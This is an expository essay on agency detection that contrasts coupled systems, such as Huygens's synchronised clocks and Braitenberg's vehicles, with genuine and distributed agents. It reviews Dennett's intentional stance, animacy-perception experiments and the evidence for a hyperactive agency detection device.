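# Seeing agents that are not there and missing agents that are: coupling, distributed agency and anthropomorphic intuition

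## What is the difference between an agent and a coupled system?

Agency detection is the judgment that something acts on purpose. People make this judgment about other people, animals, machines, crowds and institutions, often quickly and on little evidence. They sometimes mistakenly credit a system with intentions when its parts only influence one another, or overlook goal-directed behavior because many parts carry it out together and none is in charge.

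Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam gradually come to swing in time with each other. A thermostat turns a boiler on when the room cools and off when it warms. When an ant colony loses its nest, scouts inspect several cavities and the whole colony ends up in one of them, usually a good one, although no ant gave an order. A firm honors its contracts and pursues the same market for decades while its entire staff turns over. These four systems differ widely, but each produces an orderly result that survives small disturbances, and it is natural to talk about what each one "wants".

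An agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts in ways that serve them. The definition leaves out language and consciousness on purpose. Philosophers have usually modelled agency on deliberate human action, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms.

Two parts are coupled when the state of one affects how the other changes. Coupling does not imply a goal. The beam couples the clocks because each pendulum shakes it slightly and the shaking reaches the other pendulum. Agents also have coupled parts (neurons in a brain, ants in a colony), so finding coupling does not settle whether an agent is present. That depends on whether the coupled whole also has goals and information that steer what it does.

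If it does, and no single part holds those goals and that information, the whole shows distributed agency. The ant colony is the standard candidate. Whether firms qualify is more contested, though the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that some organized groups are agents in their own right.

Two further terms describe what an observer does. Intent attribution means explaining or predicting something's behavior in terms of what it wants and believes. Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, above all human mental states, to something that is not human. People often do both at once, but someone can say that a colony has the goal of finding a dry nest without supposing that it worries about the rain.

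### How two clocks come to agree

In February 1665 the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens reported an "odd sympathy" between two of his pendulum clocks, hung from one wooden beam laid across two chairs. *The sympathy of two pendulum clocks* (Peña Ramirez, Olvera and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the pendulums swung in exact time but in opposite directions, and that Huygens traced the effect to small vibrations of the beam.

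A simple model shows why no goal is necessary. The textbook chapter *Synchronization Phenomena* treats each oscillator as a point moving round a circle, with one full turn per cycle. Left alone, the two points move at slightly different speeds, ω₁ and ω₂. Coupling adds a correction to each speed, and its size depends on the gap between them, φ = θ₂ − θ₁, where θ is a point's position on the circle:

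dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + (K/2) sin φ

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ − (K/2) sin φ

K is the strength of the coupling. Subtracting the first line from the second gives an equation for the gap alone, with Δω = ω₂ − ω₁:

dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

The gap stops changing when sin φ = Δω/K. A sine is always between −1 and 1, so with positive K the oscillators can settle only if |Δω| ≤ K.

If Δω = 0.1 and K = 0.5, in radians per unit of time, and the oscillators start level, the faster one initially pulls ahead at a rate of 0.1. As the gap widens, the correction grows and the faster one gains more slowly. At sin φ = 0.2, a gap of about 11.5 degrees, the correction exactly cancels the difference in speed, and the two then go round together. If something widens the gap to 20 degrees, its rate of change becomes 0.1 − 0.171, which is negative, so the gap shrinks back toward 11.5 degrees. Near this balance point, a small disturbance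 shrinks at a rate of K cos φ, about 0.49, and less than one percent of it remains after ten units of time. An observer would see two things reach agreement and restore it after a disturbance, although neither of them pursues anything.

With K = 0.05, the correction cannot cancel a difference of 0.1, so the faster oscillator keeps lapping the slower one. The change from drifting to locking is abrupt. In an example from *Synchronization Phenomena* with Δω = 1, the gap grows without limit at K = 0.9 and locks at K = 1.01. Someone who saw the motion but did not know that the coupling had strengthened slightly might well mistake the change for a decision. If K is negative, the stable gap lies near 180 degrees, the pattern Huygens saw.

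Experiments with real clocks support this, with complications. Peña Ramirez and colleagues set two large clocks with five-kilogram pendulums on a wooden table and started the pendulums from opposite positions. After about 30 minutes, the pendulums were swinging together in the same direction. The result held in more than 100 trials, and the clocks returned to it after a push to one pendulum. But the clocks also slowed down, from 0.5003 cycles per second when each ran alone to 0.4935 when they ran together, a loss of about 47 seconds an hour. The simple model doesn't predict this slowing, because its shared speed is the average of the two original speeds. The slowing matters for the question of purpose because clocks are devices for keeping time, and synchronizing made them worse at it.

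The agreement also lasts only as long as the physical coupling between the clocks. In *Huygens synchronization of two clocks*, Oliveira and Melo (2015) fixed two clocks to an aluminum rail on a wall and found that they settled close to opposite phase. The coupling vanished when the support was fiberboard or fiberglass. According to Science News, a heavy enough support also prevents coupling because it does not move. Without the coupling, nothing in either clock restores the agreement by other means.

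William James used the same contrast to separate living things from mechanical ones in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, quoted in WIST, 2012). Iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in between, but Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", James wrote, and the path can change. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) draws a similar distinction, in which goals play the role in agents that equilibria play in other systems. The clocks' 11.5 degrees is an equilibrium, so their return to it after a push is weak evidence of a goal, since a marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom.

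Coupling can produce the same appearance when every part is an agent. Audiences sometimes fall into rhythmic applause, which *Synchronization Phenomena* explains with the many-oscillator version of the clock model. The threshold coupling needed for unison is K_c = 2/(π g(0)), where g(0) is larger when people's natural clapping speeds cluster more tightly around the average. When people clap slowly, their speeds are close together, so the threshold is low and they clap in unison. To show special enthusiasm, they roughly double their speed, which spreads the speeds out, raises the threshold, and breaks up the unison. A listener who took unison as a sign of a common will would wrongly conclude that the audience had lost interest when it was most enthusiastic.

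### The intentional stance

The best-known philosophical account of intent attribution applies to far more than deliberate human action. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. A predictor taking the physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. One taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. One taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

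The rules for attributing beliefs and desires to a system are fairly definite. We attribute to it the true beliefs that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. We also attribute basic desires, which for humans include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation. The method rarely yields exact predictions, but it rules out a great deal. For example, a typical chess position has very many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit.

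Dennett also makes the stronger claim that anything this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In his view, there is no further fact about whether it really believes. One objection is that this would make everything a believer, even a lectern. The lectern stays where it is, just as it would if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted to remain there. Dennett answers that attributing this belief and desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict what it will do, because we already knew it wouldn't move and chose them to fit.

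Dennett credits a harder objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every human movement from the particles up, without thinking of anyone as wanting anything. Belief would then seem to be a convenience for observers with limited powers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians would foresee every motion of the fingers and vibration of the vocal cords, but they would not see that countless other motions would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The stance's success is a matter of objective fact, even though the observer chooses whether to adopt it.

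The thermostat is at the bottom of this scale. It might have half a dozen beliefs, and they are barely about temperature, since the same device with other attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As it gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it becomes harder to find another setting in which its internal organization would work. Predictive success is therefore a demanding standard for versatile systems, because only a system with a rich internal structure could meet it. Dennett sees no point between the thermostat and the human being at which real representation suddenly begins.

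### What successful prediction leaves open

A record of successful predictions covers only the conditions in which they were made. It does not show why they succeeded, and without knowing why, there is little basis for saying whether they will keep succeeding in new conditions. Dennett grants that the record does not explain the success. He writes that the strategy works on people because evolution designed them to believe and want roughly what they ought to, an answer he calls true and uninformative. In 1981, nobody knew how the machinery does this. He also notes that the design stance stops working on an alarm clock full of liquid helium.

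Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* describes a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. The chameleon seems to want the fly and to think that this will get it. But suppose a single, simple causal link connects the fly's position to the tongue's movement. As long as flies keep arriving in the usual way, both explanations predict the same behavior. Their predictions would differ if the usual movement stopped producing food, because an animal that wanted food might try something else.

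Someone defending the stance can reply that reliable prediction has to include new conditions as well as familiar ones. That is a reasonable reading of the view, but it requires evidence that the system will remain predictable in conditions nobody has tried. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on the implications for AI safety, endorses the behavioral definition but still concludes that knowledge of the mechanism seems the best guide to how a system will handle new inputs. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand that they give an answer in every possible state of the world. This defends everyday talk of belief but doesn't help anyone predict behavior outside the range where the approximation holds.

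Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes two ways of investigating whether something is an agent: from behavior alone, as a field biologist would study a new species, or from internal organization, as a physiologist would. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, combines elements of both. His unity condition requires that talk of beliefs and desires bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal after food may run, climb, dig or keep still, in response to different sights, sounds and smells. "It is trying to get food" unites all of these, and no single physical mechanism does. Bennett observes that a thermostat fails the condition because one mechanism, a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, covers everything that "it wants the room at 68" was meant to explain.

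Donald Davidson, another philosopher, took this to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when a scientist discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that the distinction depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. He also treats the condition as a matter of degree, and says that in intermediate cases talk of goals is permissible but not very good.

The two philosophers differ over the thermostat mostly in where on a continuous scale they think the word "belief" becomes misleading, and the choice matters little. The clocks are a clearer case. The equation predicts when they will lock and at what angle. Saying that they "want to agree" predicts only that they will lock, which is wrong whenever the coupling is weak. When more is at stake, Bennett's condition is the safer guide, because a system's reaching one result in varied ways is evidence that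 it will still reach that result when a familiar way is blocked. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set stricter requirements, including that an agent regulate its own coupling with its surroundings, which neither clock does.

### Three errors

A false alarm is the judgment that an agent is present when there is only coupling. For example, someone who hears an audience start to clap in unison may look for the person who organized it. An account of the coupling corrects a false alarm if it predicts everything the supposed goal predicted and something more, such as the breakdown of unison when people clap faster.

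A miss is the judgment that no agent is present when one is. Someone who follows ants one at a time sees each respond to what it happens to meet, and may conclude that nothing in the colony selects a nest. In an extreme version, Nozick's Martians predict every movement correctly but do not see that different movements would have led to the same result. To correct this error, the observer has to vary the circumstances and see whether the whole still reaches its goal, because more detail about the parts will not show this.

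Misplacement is the error of rightly sensing an agent but locating it in the wrong part of the system. The word "queen" suggests a ruler, but an ant queen lays eggs and does not direct the choice of nest. Outsiders can make the same mistake about a firm when they treat a policy as the chief executive's personal wish and expect it to end when the executive resigns. Some organizations do depend on one person, so whether the policy ends depends on the organization. If the leader leaves and the behavior continues, the observer located the agent in the wrong part.

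Correcting one error can lead to another. An investigator who shows that no individual planned a pattern has ruled out one location for an agent, but has not shown that nothing was pursuing the result. An investigator who concluded that about the ants would miss an agent that is there.

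## What makes moving shapes and simple machines look as if they want something?

People usually decide that something is an agent before anyone has tested it in new circumstances, largely from how it moves. A thing seems more like an agent if it starts moving without a push, follows a target, takes an efficient path around obstacles, or responds to what the observer does. People also more readily attribute minds to things that move at about a human pace. None of these cues, as psychologists call them, requires a face or a body, so experimenters can produce them with cardboard shapes or discs on a screen and see when the impression of an agent appears and disappears.

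### Triangles that fight

The best-known demonstration is a film, about two and a half minutes long, that the psychologists Heider and Simmel (1944) made for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living things, mostly as people and in two cases as birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman, she escapes with one of them, and the other breaks down the walls of the room in a rage. The remaining viewer described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

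Another 36 women were told to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or domineering. Their agreement shows how uniformly viewers read character from movement, but only the answers of the first 34, who had no such instruction, can show whether viewers see people without being told to.

Whether a shape moved on its own seems to have determined whether viewers saw it as a character. When a triangle and the door moved together in contact in Heider and Simmel's film, every viewer saw the triangle push or pull the door, and none saw the door push the triangle. The contact doesn't show which one is pushing, because both move at the same moment. Heider and Simmel attributed the viewers' interpretation to the rest of the film, in which the triangles and the disc move on their own but the door moves only when something is touching it. They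 argued that if these roles were exchanged, the door would seem to push the triangle.

Heider and Simmel also showed the film backward to 44 more women. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. The small triangle now seemed to hit the large one, instead of the reverse, because viewers take whichever shape moves first to be the cause. In the chase around the house, the small triangle and the disc now moved behind the large triangle. Of the nine viewers who clearly said who was responsible for this, four thought that the pair were chasing the large triangle and five thought that it was leading them. Each interpretation fitted the character that the viewer had already given the large triangle, such as a coward in flight or a businessman showing a house to buyers. People can therefore see agents in moving shapes without being able to tell from the movement which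 one is in charge.

These viewers may not have been mistaken. In *Belief as explanation*, Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025) object to using the film as evidence that people see agents where there are none. Heider and Simmel designed the shapes to move like agents, and only living things, or things designed to mimic them, move that way. The viewers also did not believe that the shapes were really alive and in love. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, the viewers detected the experimenter's mind and were describing the scene they thought the film portrayed.

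In their 1944 paper, Heider and Simmel include the line "T and t fight, T wins" in their summary of the film because they found that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated. Describing the shapes this way is not an error, just as it is not an error to say that a cartoon mouse is frightened. The film is therefore good evidence that people are sensitive to certain cues. It is poor evidence of a bias toward false alarms, such as the one that theorists of a "hyperactive agency detection device" (HADD) propose, because it never shows viewers ambiguous movement that has no agent behind it.

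### Chasing and pointing

Written descriptions also can't show whether people saw a fight or worked out that the film was meant to depict one. Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), in *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, therefore gave people tasks they could pass or fail. Discs moved around a screen, and in some displays one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep". The researchers varied how directly the wolf moved toward the sheep. At a setting of 0 degrees, it always headed straight for the sheep. At 30 degrees, it could head in any direction within a 60-degree window centered on the sheep, so it still closed in but less directly. People detected direct pursuit well, but were worse at detecting pursuit as the window widened.

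In another task, people steered the sheep themselves and had to identify the wolf among the discs and avoid it. They did worst when the wolf's pursuit was moderately direct. When it came straight at them, they could see it and flee, and when it wandered widely, it chased too poorly to be much of a threat. In between, it approached effectively but too indirectly for them to notice, so they missed a chasing agent under controlled conditions.

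Finding a chase also takes effort. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* compared searching for a chase with searching for objects of identical color. Each object added to the display lengthened the search for a chase about twice as much as the search for identical colors. People may recognize a chase at once when they look at the right pair of discs, but they don't immediately notice that pair among many others.

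Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010), in *The Wolfpack Effect*, then removed the pursuit. Several dart-shaped figures moved at random, but each kept turning to point at a moving disc. The darts seemed to be hunting the disc together. This impression disappeared when the darts moved the same way but pointed at right angles to the disc. Darts that pointed at the disc also made it harder to detect a real chase in the same display, and people steering the disc avoided them, even though these darts pursued it no more than the perpendicular ones did.

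This partly answers Willard and Russell-Wilks, because someone who is merely retelling a story has no reason to steer around harmless shapes. People acted on the impression of a hunt even though the darts were not pursuing anything. They had detected a real relation between the shapes and read a purpose into it. A program made each dart's direction depend on the disc's position, which is a coupling, and outside the laboratory most things that keep facing a moving target are watching it.

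### Two sensors and two wheels

Most experiments on chasing produce it with a fairly simple computer rule, often called "heat-seeking", as *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* (2023) points out. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had already shown that pursuit does not need a computer. The book describes imaginary carts, and one of the simplest has a light sensor on each side of its front and a motor on each of its two rear wheels. A wire connects each sensor to one wheel's motor, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that wheel turns.

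Call the sensor readings s_L and s_R and the wheel speeds v_L and v_R, for left and right. If each wire stays on its own side, then

v_L = g s_L and v_R = g s_R

and if the wires cross, then

v_L = g s_R and v_R = g s_L

where g is the speed that one unit of light produces. A cart turns toward its slower wheel. Its rate of turning to the left, in radians per second, is (v_R − v_L)/w, where w is the distance between the wheels.

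Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 10 and the right reads 7. Let g be one centimeter per second and w be 10 centimeters. With uncrossed wires, the left wheel runs at 10 centimeters per second and the right wheel at 7. The cart turns right, away from the lamp, at 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, per second. Both readings fall as it gets farther away, so it slows down. It looks as if it were afraid of the light and calmed down at a distance.

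With crossed wires, the left wheel runs at 7 centimeters per second and the right wheel at 10. This cart turns left at the same rate until the lamp is straight ahead and both sensors read the same, then drives at the lamp. Halving the distance to a small lamp quadruples the light on each sensor, so the cart speeds up until it hits. Braitenberg called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive, though they have the same parts and start at the same average speed of 8.5 centimeters per second.

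The equation for the clocks covers both carts. Let α be the angle between the direction in which the cart is heading and the direction of the lamp. If the sensors take in light from all sides and the lamp is far away compared with the gap between them, the two readings differ by an amount roughly proportional to sin α. Counting only the effect of the cart's turning, the angle changes as follows:

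crossed wires: dα/dt = −k sin α

uncrossed wires: dα/dt = +k sin α

Here k is positive and grows with the brightness and nearness of the lamp. The crossed cart behaves like two clocks with the same natural speed. Small errors in its heading shrink until it faces the lamp. The uncrossed cart behaves like clocks with a negative K. Even the slightest error in its heading grows until the lamp is directly behind it, as Huygens's pendulums settled in opposite phase.

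Braitenberg then reversed the effect of light, so that a brighter light slows the wheel. With a speed of 20 minus the reading, the same lamp gives two more characters:

| Wires | Effect of light on the wheel | Left and right wheel speeds | What the cart does | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrossed | speeds it up | 10, 7 | turns away and slows with distance | fear |
| Crossed | speeds it up | 7, 10 | turns toward the lamp and rams it | attack |
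| Uncrossed | slows it down | 10, 13 | turns toward the lamp and stops near it | love |
| Crossed | slows it down | 13, 10 | turns away and speeds up as the light fades | exploration |

Someone who watched these carts without seeing the wires would probably imagine more machinery than they contain. Braitenberg thought that it is easy to build a small device that behaves in an interesting way but hard to work out from its behavior how it is built, and that people who try tend to overestimate its complexity.

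Bennett's unity condition gives a reason not to say that the crossed cart wants to destroy the lamp. One mechanism, a pair of wires, accounts for everything the cart does. A sheet of glass in front of the lamp would quickly show this, because the cart would press against the glass with its wheels turning, as the iron filings press against James's card.

Infants seem to notice whether a movement is an efficient way to reach a target. Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Bíró (1995), in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, showed infants an animated circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. Once the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it took the straight path, which suggests that they had expected the straight path. Infants who had first seen the same jump with no barrier in the way showed no such expectation. Both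 groups had watched the same motion toward the same target, but the jump made sense as a way of getting there only when there was a barrier to clear. An efficient path is therefore a more demanding cue than self-started movement. Braitenberg's carts would not produce this cue, though any program that calculates shortest routes would.

### An object that answers

The remaining cue is responsiveness. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, tested it on 83 infants aged 12 months. Infants of this age tend to look where a person turns to look, and the researchers wanted to know whether they would do the same for an object that was plainly not a person. They built a shapeless object about the size of a dog, covered it in brown fake fur, and hid a light and a beeper inside. It had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants and no face for others.

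Each infant spent a minute opposite the object. In the responsive version, it beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed when the infant moved. In the unresponsive version, it beeped and flashed just as often, but on a schedule copied from an infant in the responsive group, regardless of what the infant in front of it did. Then the object beeped and turned 45 degrees to one side, and the researchers counted the infant's looks in that direction and subtracted looks in the opposite direction. Another group faced a responsive adult stranger instead of the object.

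| What the infant faced | Average score |
|---|---|
| Responsive person | 1.62 |
| Responsive object with a face | 1.54 |
| Responsive object without a face | 1.35 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 1.18 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | −0.46 |

Every score except the last differed reliably from zero. Either a face or responsiveness was enough, having both added little, and a real person did no better than the furry object with both. The object with neither also moved by itself, had a front and a back, and turned in exactly the same way as the others. Self-started movement was therefore not enough here, though it may have led people to see Heider and Simmel's triangles as characters.

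In an earlier experiment by Johnson, adults explained the object's turning by saying, for example, that it was looking around the room, but only in the versions that infants also followed. In the other versions, most adults described a brown thing that made noise and turned.

Beier and Spelke (2012), in *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze*, caution that studies of this kind cannot show on their own that infants understand that a look is about its target. An infant might turn the same way as someone else without supposing that the other person sees anything. Johnson and colleagues agree that their results leave this open. The results do count against the simpler idea that a certain shape or turning motion steers infants' eyes, since the object that failed to direct their gaze had both.

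If the infants did take the furry object for an agent, they were wrong only about where the agent was. Experimenters hidden behind a curtain controlled the object, and its well-timed beeps depended on someone paying attention.

### Finding someone by touch

An infant facing a beeping object takes part in an exchange that someone else controls. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, studied what happens when both sides search for each other with almost no information. Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, describe the experiment in detail.

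Ten pairs of people took part, blindfolded and in separate rooms. Each person used a mouse to move a sensor four pixels wide along an invisible line of 600 pixels, joined at the ends to form a loop. Whenever the sensor met something, small pins pressed against a finger of their free hand. The pins were either on or off, so everything the sensor met felt the same.

Each person could meet a fixed object, the partner's sensor, or a lure that stayed 50 pixels from the partner's sensor and copied its every movement. When the two sensors met, both people felt the pins, but when someone touched the lure, only that person did. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares touching the partner to meeting someone's eyes, and touching the lure to looking at someone who is looking away.

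The participants knew that they would encounter a fixed object, a moving object and another person, but not that the moving object, the lure, copied that person's movements. According to *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, they clicked the mouse whenever they thought they had found their partner, in three five-minute sessions. The lure moved exactly as the partner did, so participants could not tell the two apart by their patterns of movement, and the only difference was that the partner could respond.

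The researchers assigned each click to whatever had caused the touches in the preceding two seconds.

| | Partner | Lure | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Share of touches | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Clicks relative to touches | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

As individuals, the participants failed the hard part of the task, which was to tell their partners from the lures. The top row shows that they clicked on their partners almost three times as often as on the lures, but they also touched their partners about three and a half times as often. If they had been equally likely to click after either kind of touch, their clicks would have favored the partner by the same three and a half to one, so a touch from the lure was slightly more likely to lead to a click. They succeeded because they spent so much more time in contact with each other than with the lures.

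This happened because nearly everyone who explores by touch has a habit of turning back after meeting something. Suppose Ana crosses the lure attached to Ben. She feels it and reverses, but Ben has felt nothing, so he carries on and takes the lure with him. If she crosses Ben himself, both feel the touch and reverse, so they meet again and keep sweeping back and forth over each other. Lenay and Stewart call this an attractor, a state that the pair tend to stay in once they reach it. It can drift along the line, and neither of them has to plan it.

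Ana herself rules out the fixed object. It is always where she left it, so she soon identifies it and rarely clicks on it. She clicks when she keeps meeting something but can't work out where it is. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't stop her from clicking on the lure. If Ben happens to be sweeping over something 50 pixels away from her, his lure will sweep back and forth over her, and she will probably click on it.

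In *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka reproduced the situation using simulated agents with artificially evolved control systems. They too concluded that the sorting results from the interaction as a whole, and that neither party needs to perceive that the other is responding. Coupling provides knowledge about agents in this case, although it led to error with Huygens's clocks.

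People can learn to use the effects of the coupling to tell objects apart. In a later experiment with 20 participants, Lenay and Stewart replaced the pins with three sounds, a car horn, a truck horn and a bicycle bell, and asked people to work out which sound belonged to which kind of object. Participants swept back and forth over whatever they met and tried to stay in contact with it, and they could now notice which of the moving sounds stayed with them. By the last of four two-minute sessions, 17 of the 20 matched all three sounds correctly. When one person had a perfect session, their partner did too 77 percent of the time, compared with the 59 percent expected by chance, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. *The Feeling Is Mutual*, which used a similar setup with a vibrating motor, found that people had a clearer sense of the other's presence when they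 recognized each other, but not when only one recognized the other.

How much someone can learn from a lasting exchange depends on what else nearby can respond. On Ana's line, only Ben reacted to her touch, so continued contact was good evidence of a person. A program with the single rule "reverse on contact" would have kept her in contact just as well, with no idea that she was there, just as a Braitenberg cart has no idea of the lamp it responds to.

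## Did evolution make people see agents that are not there?

A well-known theory offers an evolutionary reason why the cues that make a shape look alive work quickly and on little evidence. For our ancestors, mistaking the wind for a predator wasted a little energy, but missing a real predator could be fatal, so natural selection would have favored people who detected too many agents over those who detected too few. The theory began as an explanation of religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Approaches to Religion* gives that version, in which a tendency that helped people avoid predators also led them to see humanlike agents in nature and in religion.

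The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed an early version of this idea in 1980 and expanded it in 1993. As Andersen (2019) recounts in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, Guthrie holds that everything people perceive is open to several interpretations, so perceiving is like betting. The best bet is the interpretation that would matter most if it were true, which is often a person or an animal. Mistaking a stick for a snake does a walker little harm, but the reverse mistake may do a great deal. People therefore try interpreting what they perceive as an agent first, and turn to other interpretations only if that fails.

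The psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism HADD in 2000 and developed the idea in a 2004 book. In Barrett's account, the device only registers that an agent is present, and a separate ability to reason about minds supplies the agent's beliefs and desires (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019, *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*). Guthrie expects false alarms about equally often in most situations, whereas Barrett expects more of them when people are hunting or feel hunted. Barrett's version is easier to test, because it implies that frightened people should detect more agents that are not there.

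### What the costs justify

The argument from predators applies error management theory, which holds that when one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, selection favors making the less harmful one more often. A short calculation shows how much caution is beneficial.

Someone hears a rustle, and p is the probability that a predator made it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which here means fleeing from the wind, and M the cost of a miss, which means staying when a predator is there. Fleeing is a mistake only if there is no predator, so its average cost is (1 − p)F. Staying is a mistake only if there is one, so its average cost is pM. Fleeing is the better choice when

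pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M)

With F = 1 and M = 99, the threshold is 1/100, so it is worth fleeing from anything that has more than a 1 percent chance of being a predator. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, use the ratio z = M/F, which turns the threshold into 1/(1 + z), and they point out that modest differences in harm produce most of the drop in the threshold. When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 25 percent when a miss is three times as harmful as a false alarm, and to 10 percent at nine times. Raising the ratio from nine to 99 lowers it by only another nine points. But if every flight means abandoning a meal, so that F rises to 11 while M stays at 99, the threshold goes back up to 10 percent.

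McKay and Efferson's main point, however, is that this calculation concerns what to do and gives no reason to believe anything false. Suppose a forager knows that 2 rustles in 100 come from predators. Over 100 rustles, the forager would lose 98 by fleeing every time and 198 by staying every time, so the forager runs from all of them, 98 times unnecessarily. The forager's belief is exactly right, though an onlooker might conclude that this person sees predators everywhere. McKay and Efferson use the same percentages to explain why George Clooney might approach every woman he meets while knowing that 98 percent will turn him down.

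An exaggerated belief could even make the forager worse off. Suppose that only 1 rustle in 200 comes from a predator. Over 200 rustles, a forager who always stays loses 99 units and one who always flees loses 199, so staying is better. A forager who put the chance at 2 percent would flee and lose about twice as much. The threshold for fleeing already accounts for how dangerous a predator is, so inflating the probability counts that danger twice.

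A biased belief can be advantageous if something prevents people from forming accurate ones. When a noisy object is approaching, expecting it too early is better than expecting it too late, but estimating its arrival correctly and getting ready early is better still. If the brain cannot support the circuitry for accurate estimates, erring on the early side is the next best option. A defender of HADD therefore needs to identify a similar limit on detecting agents. McKay and Efferson leave open whether one exists. They add that such a limit is harder to explain if the mind consists of specialized modules that work independently, since selection could then improve each module without harming the others. Evolutionary psychologists often describe the mind this way, and HADD is usually taken to be such a module.

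Cautious behavior alone can't show that a belief is biased. People cough far more often than they need to because an unnecessary cough does much less harm than a disease, but this doesn't mean that coughing depends on an overestimate of how likely disease is.

### Frightening people in the laboratory

An experiment can help separate caution from misperception if neither a false alarm nor a miss has consequences, because an accurate observer then has no reason to prefer one mistake to the other. Maij and colleagues ran six such experiments with 233 people, mostly students, to test whether a threat would make them detect more agents.

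In four of the experiments, people watched two-second clips of moving white dots and reported whether they saw a human figure. In half the clips, 12 of the dots moved like the joints of someone walking. In the other half, the researchers scattered these dots so that they no longer formed a body. Another 48, 96 or 192 dots made the figure harder to find. In the fifth experiment, people watched moving shapes like Heider and Simmel's and reported whether the shapes were moving intentionally. In the sixth, people explored a virtual world and listened for a voice in bursts of white noise.

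The researchers measured each person's bias with a standard formula:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of real figures that the person reports, and FA is the share of empty clips in which they report one. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, with 50 percent at zero. Someone who reports 60 percent of the real figures and reports a figure in 20 percent of the empty clips has c = −½(0.25 − 0.84), or about 0.29. The score is positive when the person misses real figures at a higher rate than they report figures in empty clips. A hypersensitive detector should produce a negative score, and threat should lower it further.

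| Threat | Comparison | What people looked for | People recruited | General bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of snakes, guns and knives | Pictures of skydivers and fireworks | Walking figure | 30 | Toward "absent" |
| The same pictures | Pictures of dirty toilets and cockroaches | Walking figure | 33 | Toward "absent" |
| Horror music | Neutral music, heard by the same people | Walking figure | 31 | Toward "absent" |
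| Horror music | Neutral music, heard by different people | Walking figure | 63 | Toward "absent" |
| Horror music | Neutral music, heard by the same people | Intentional movement | 45 | Slightly toward "intentional" |
| Dark virtual basement | Virtual desert | Voice in noise | 31 | Toward "absent" |

Threat did not reliably change the bias in any of the six. The basement was the most frightening, raising average anxiety from 1.80 to 2.82 on a five-point scale, yet people reported slightly more voices in the desert. Louder noise also made them more inclined to say there was no voice, although the theory predicts more false alarms when the evidence is ambiguous.

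People did make false alarms in 26 percent of the trials without an agent. This shows that the tasks were hard and that people easily detect agents in noise, but not that they prefer false alarms to misses. In five of the six experiments, they leaned toward misses.

The failure to find an effect of threat is weaker evidence. The researchers chose their sample sizes to detect a fairly large effect, so they could have missed a small one. In the second experiment, the dirty toilets made people as anxious as the guns did. None of the threats was related to the task, since a picture of a gun is no reason to think that some dots are a person.

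Other studies have found that fear does matter. Maij and colleagues cite an experiment by Prinz and Seidel in which frightening music made people more likely to mistake a rope for a snake. This resembles Guthrie's example of the stick in the woods, but it may show only that frightened people see frightening things. If the effect is specific to agents, the same music should not make people more likely to mistake a harmless shape for a falling rock. Hoskin and colleagues found that threatening pictures led to more false reports of speech, but only among temperamentally anxious people.

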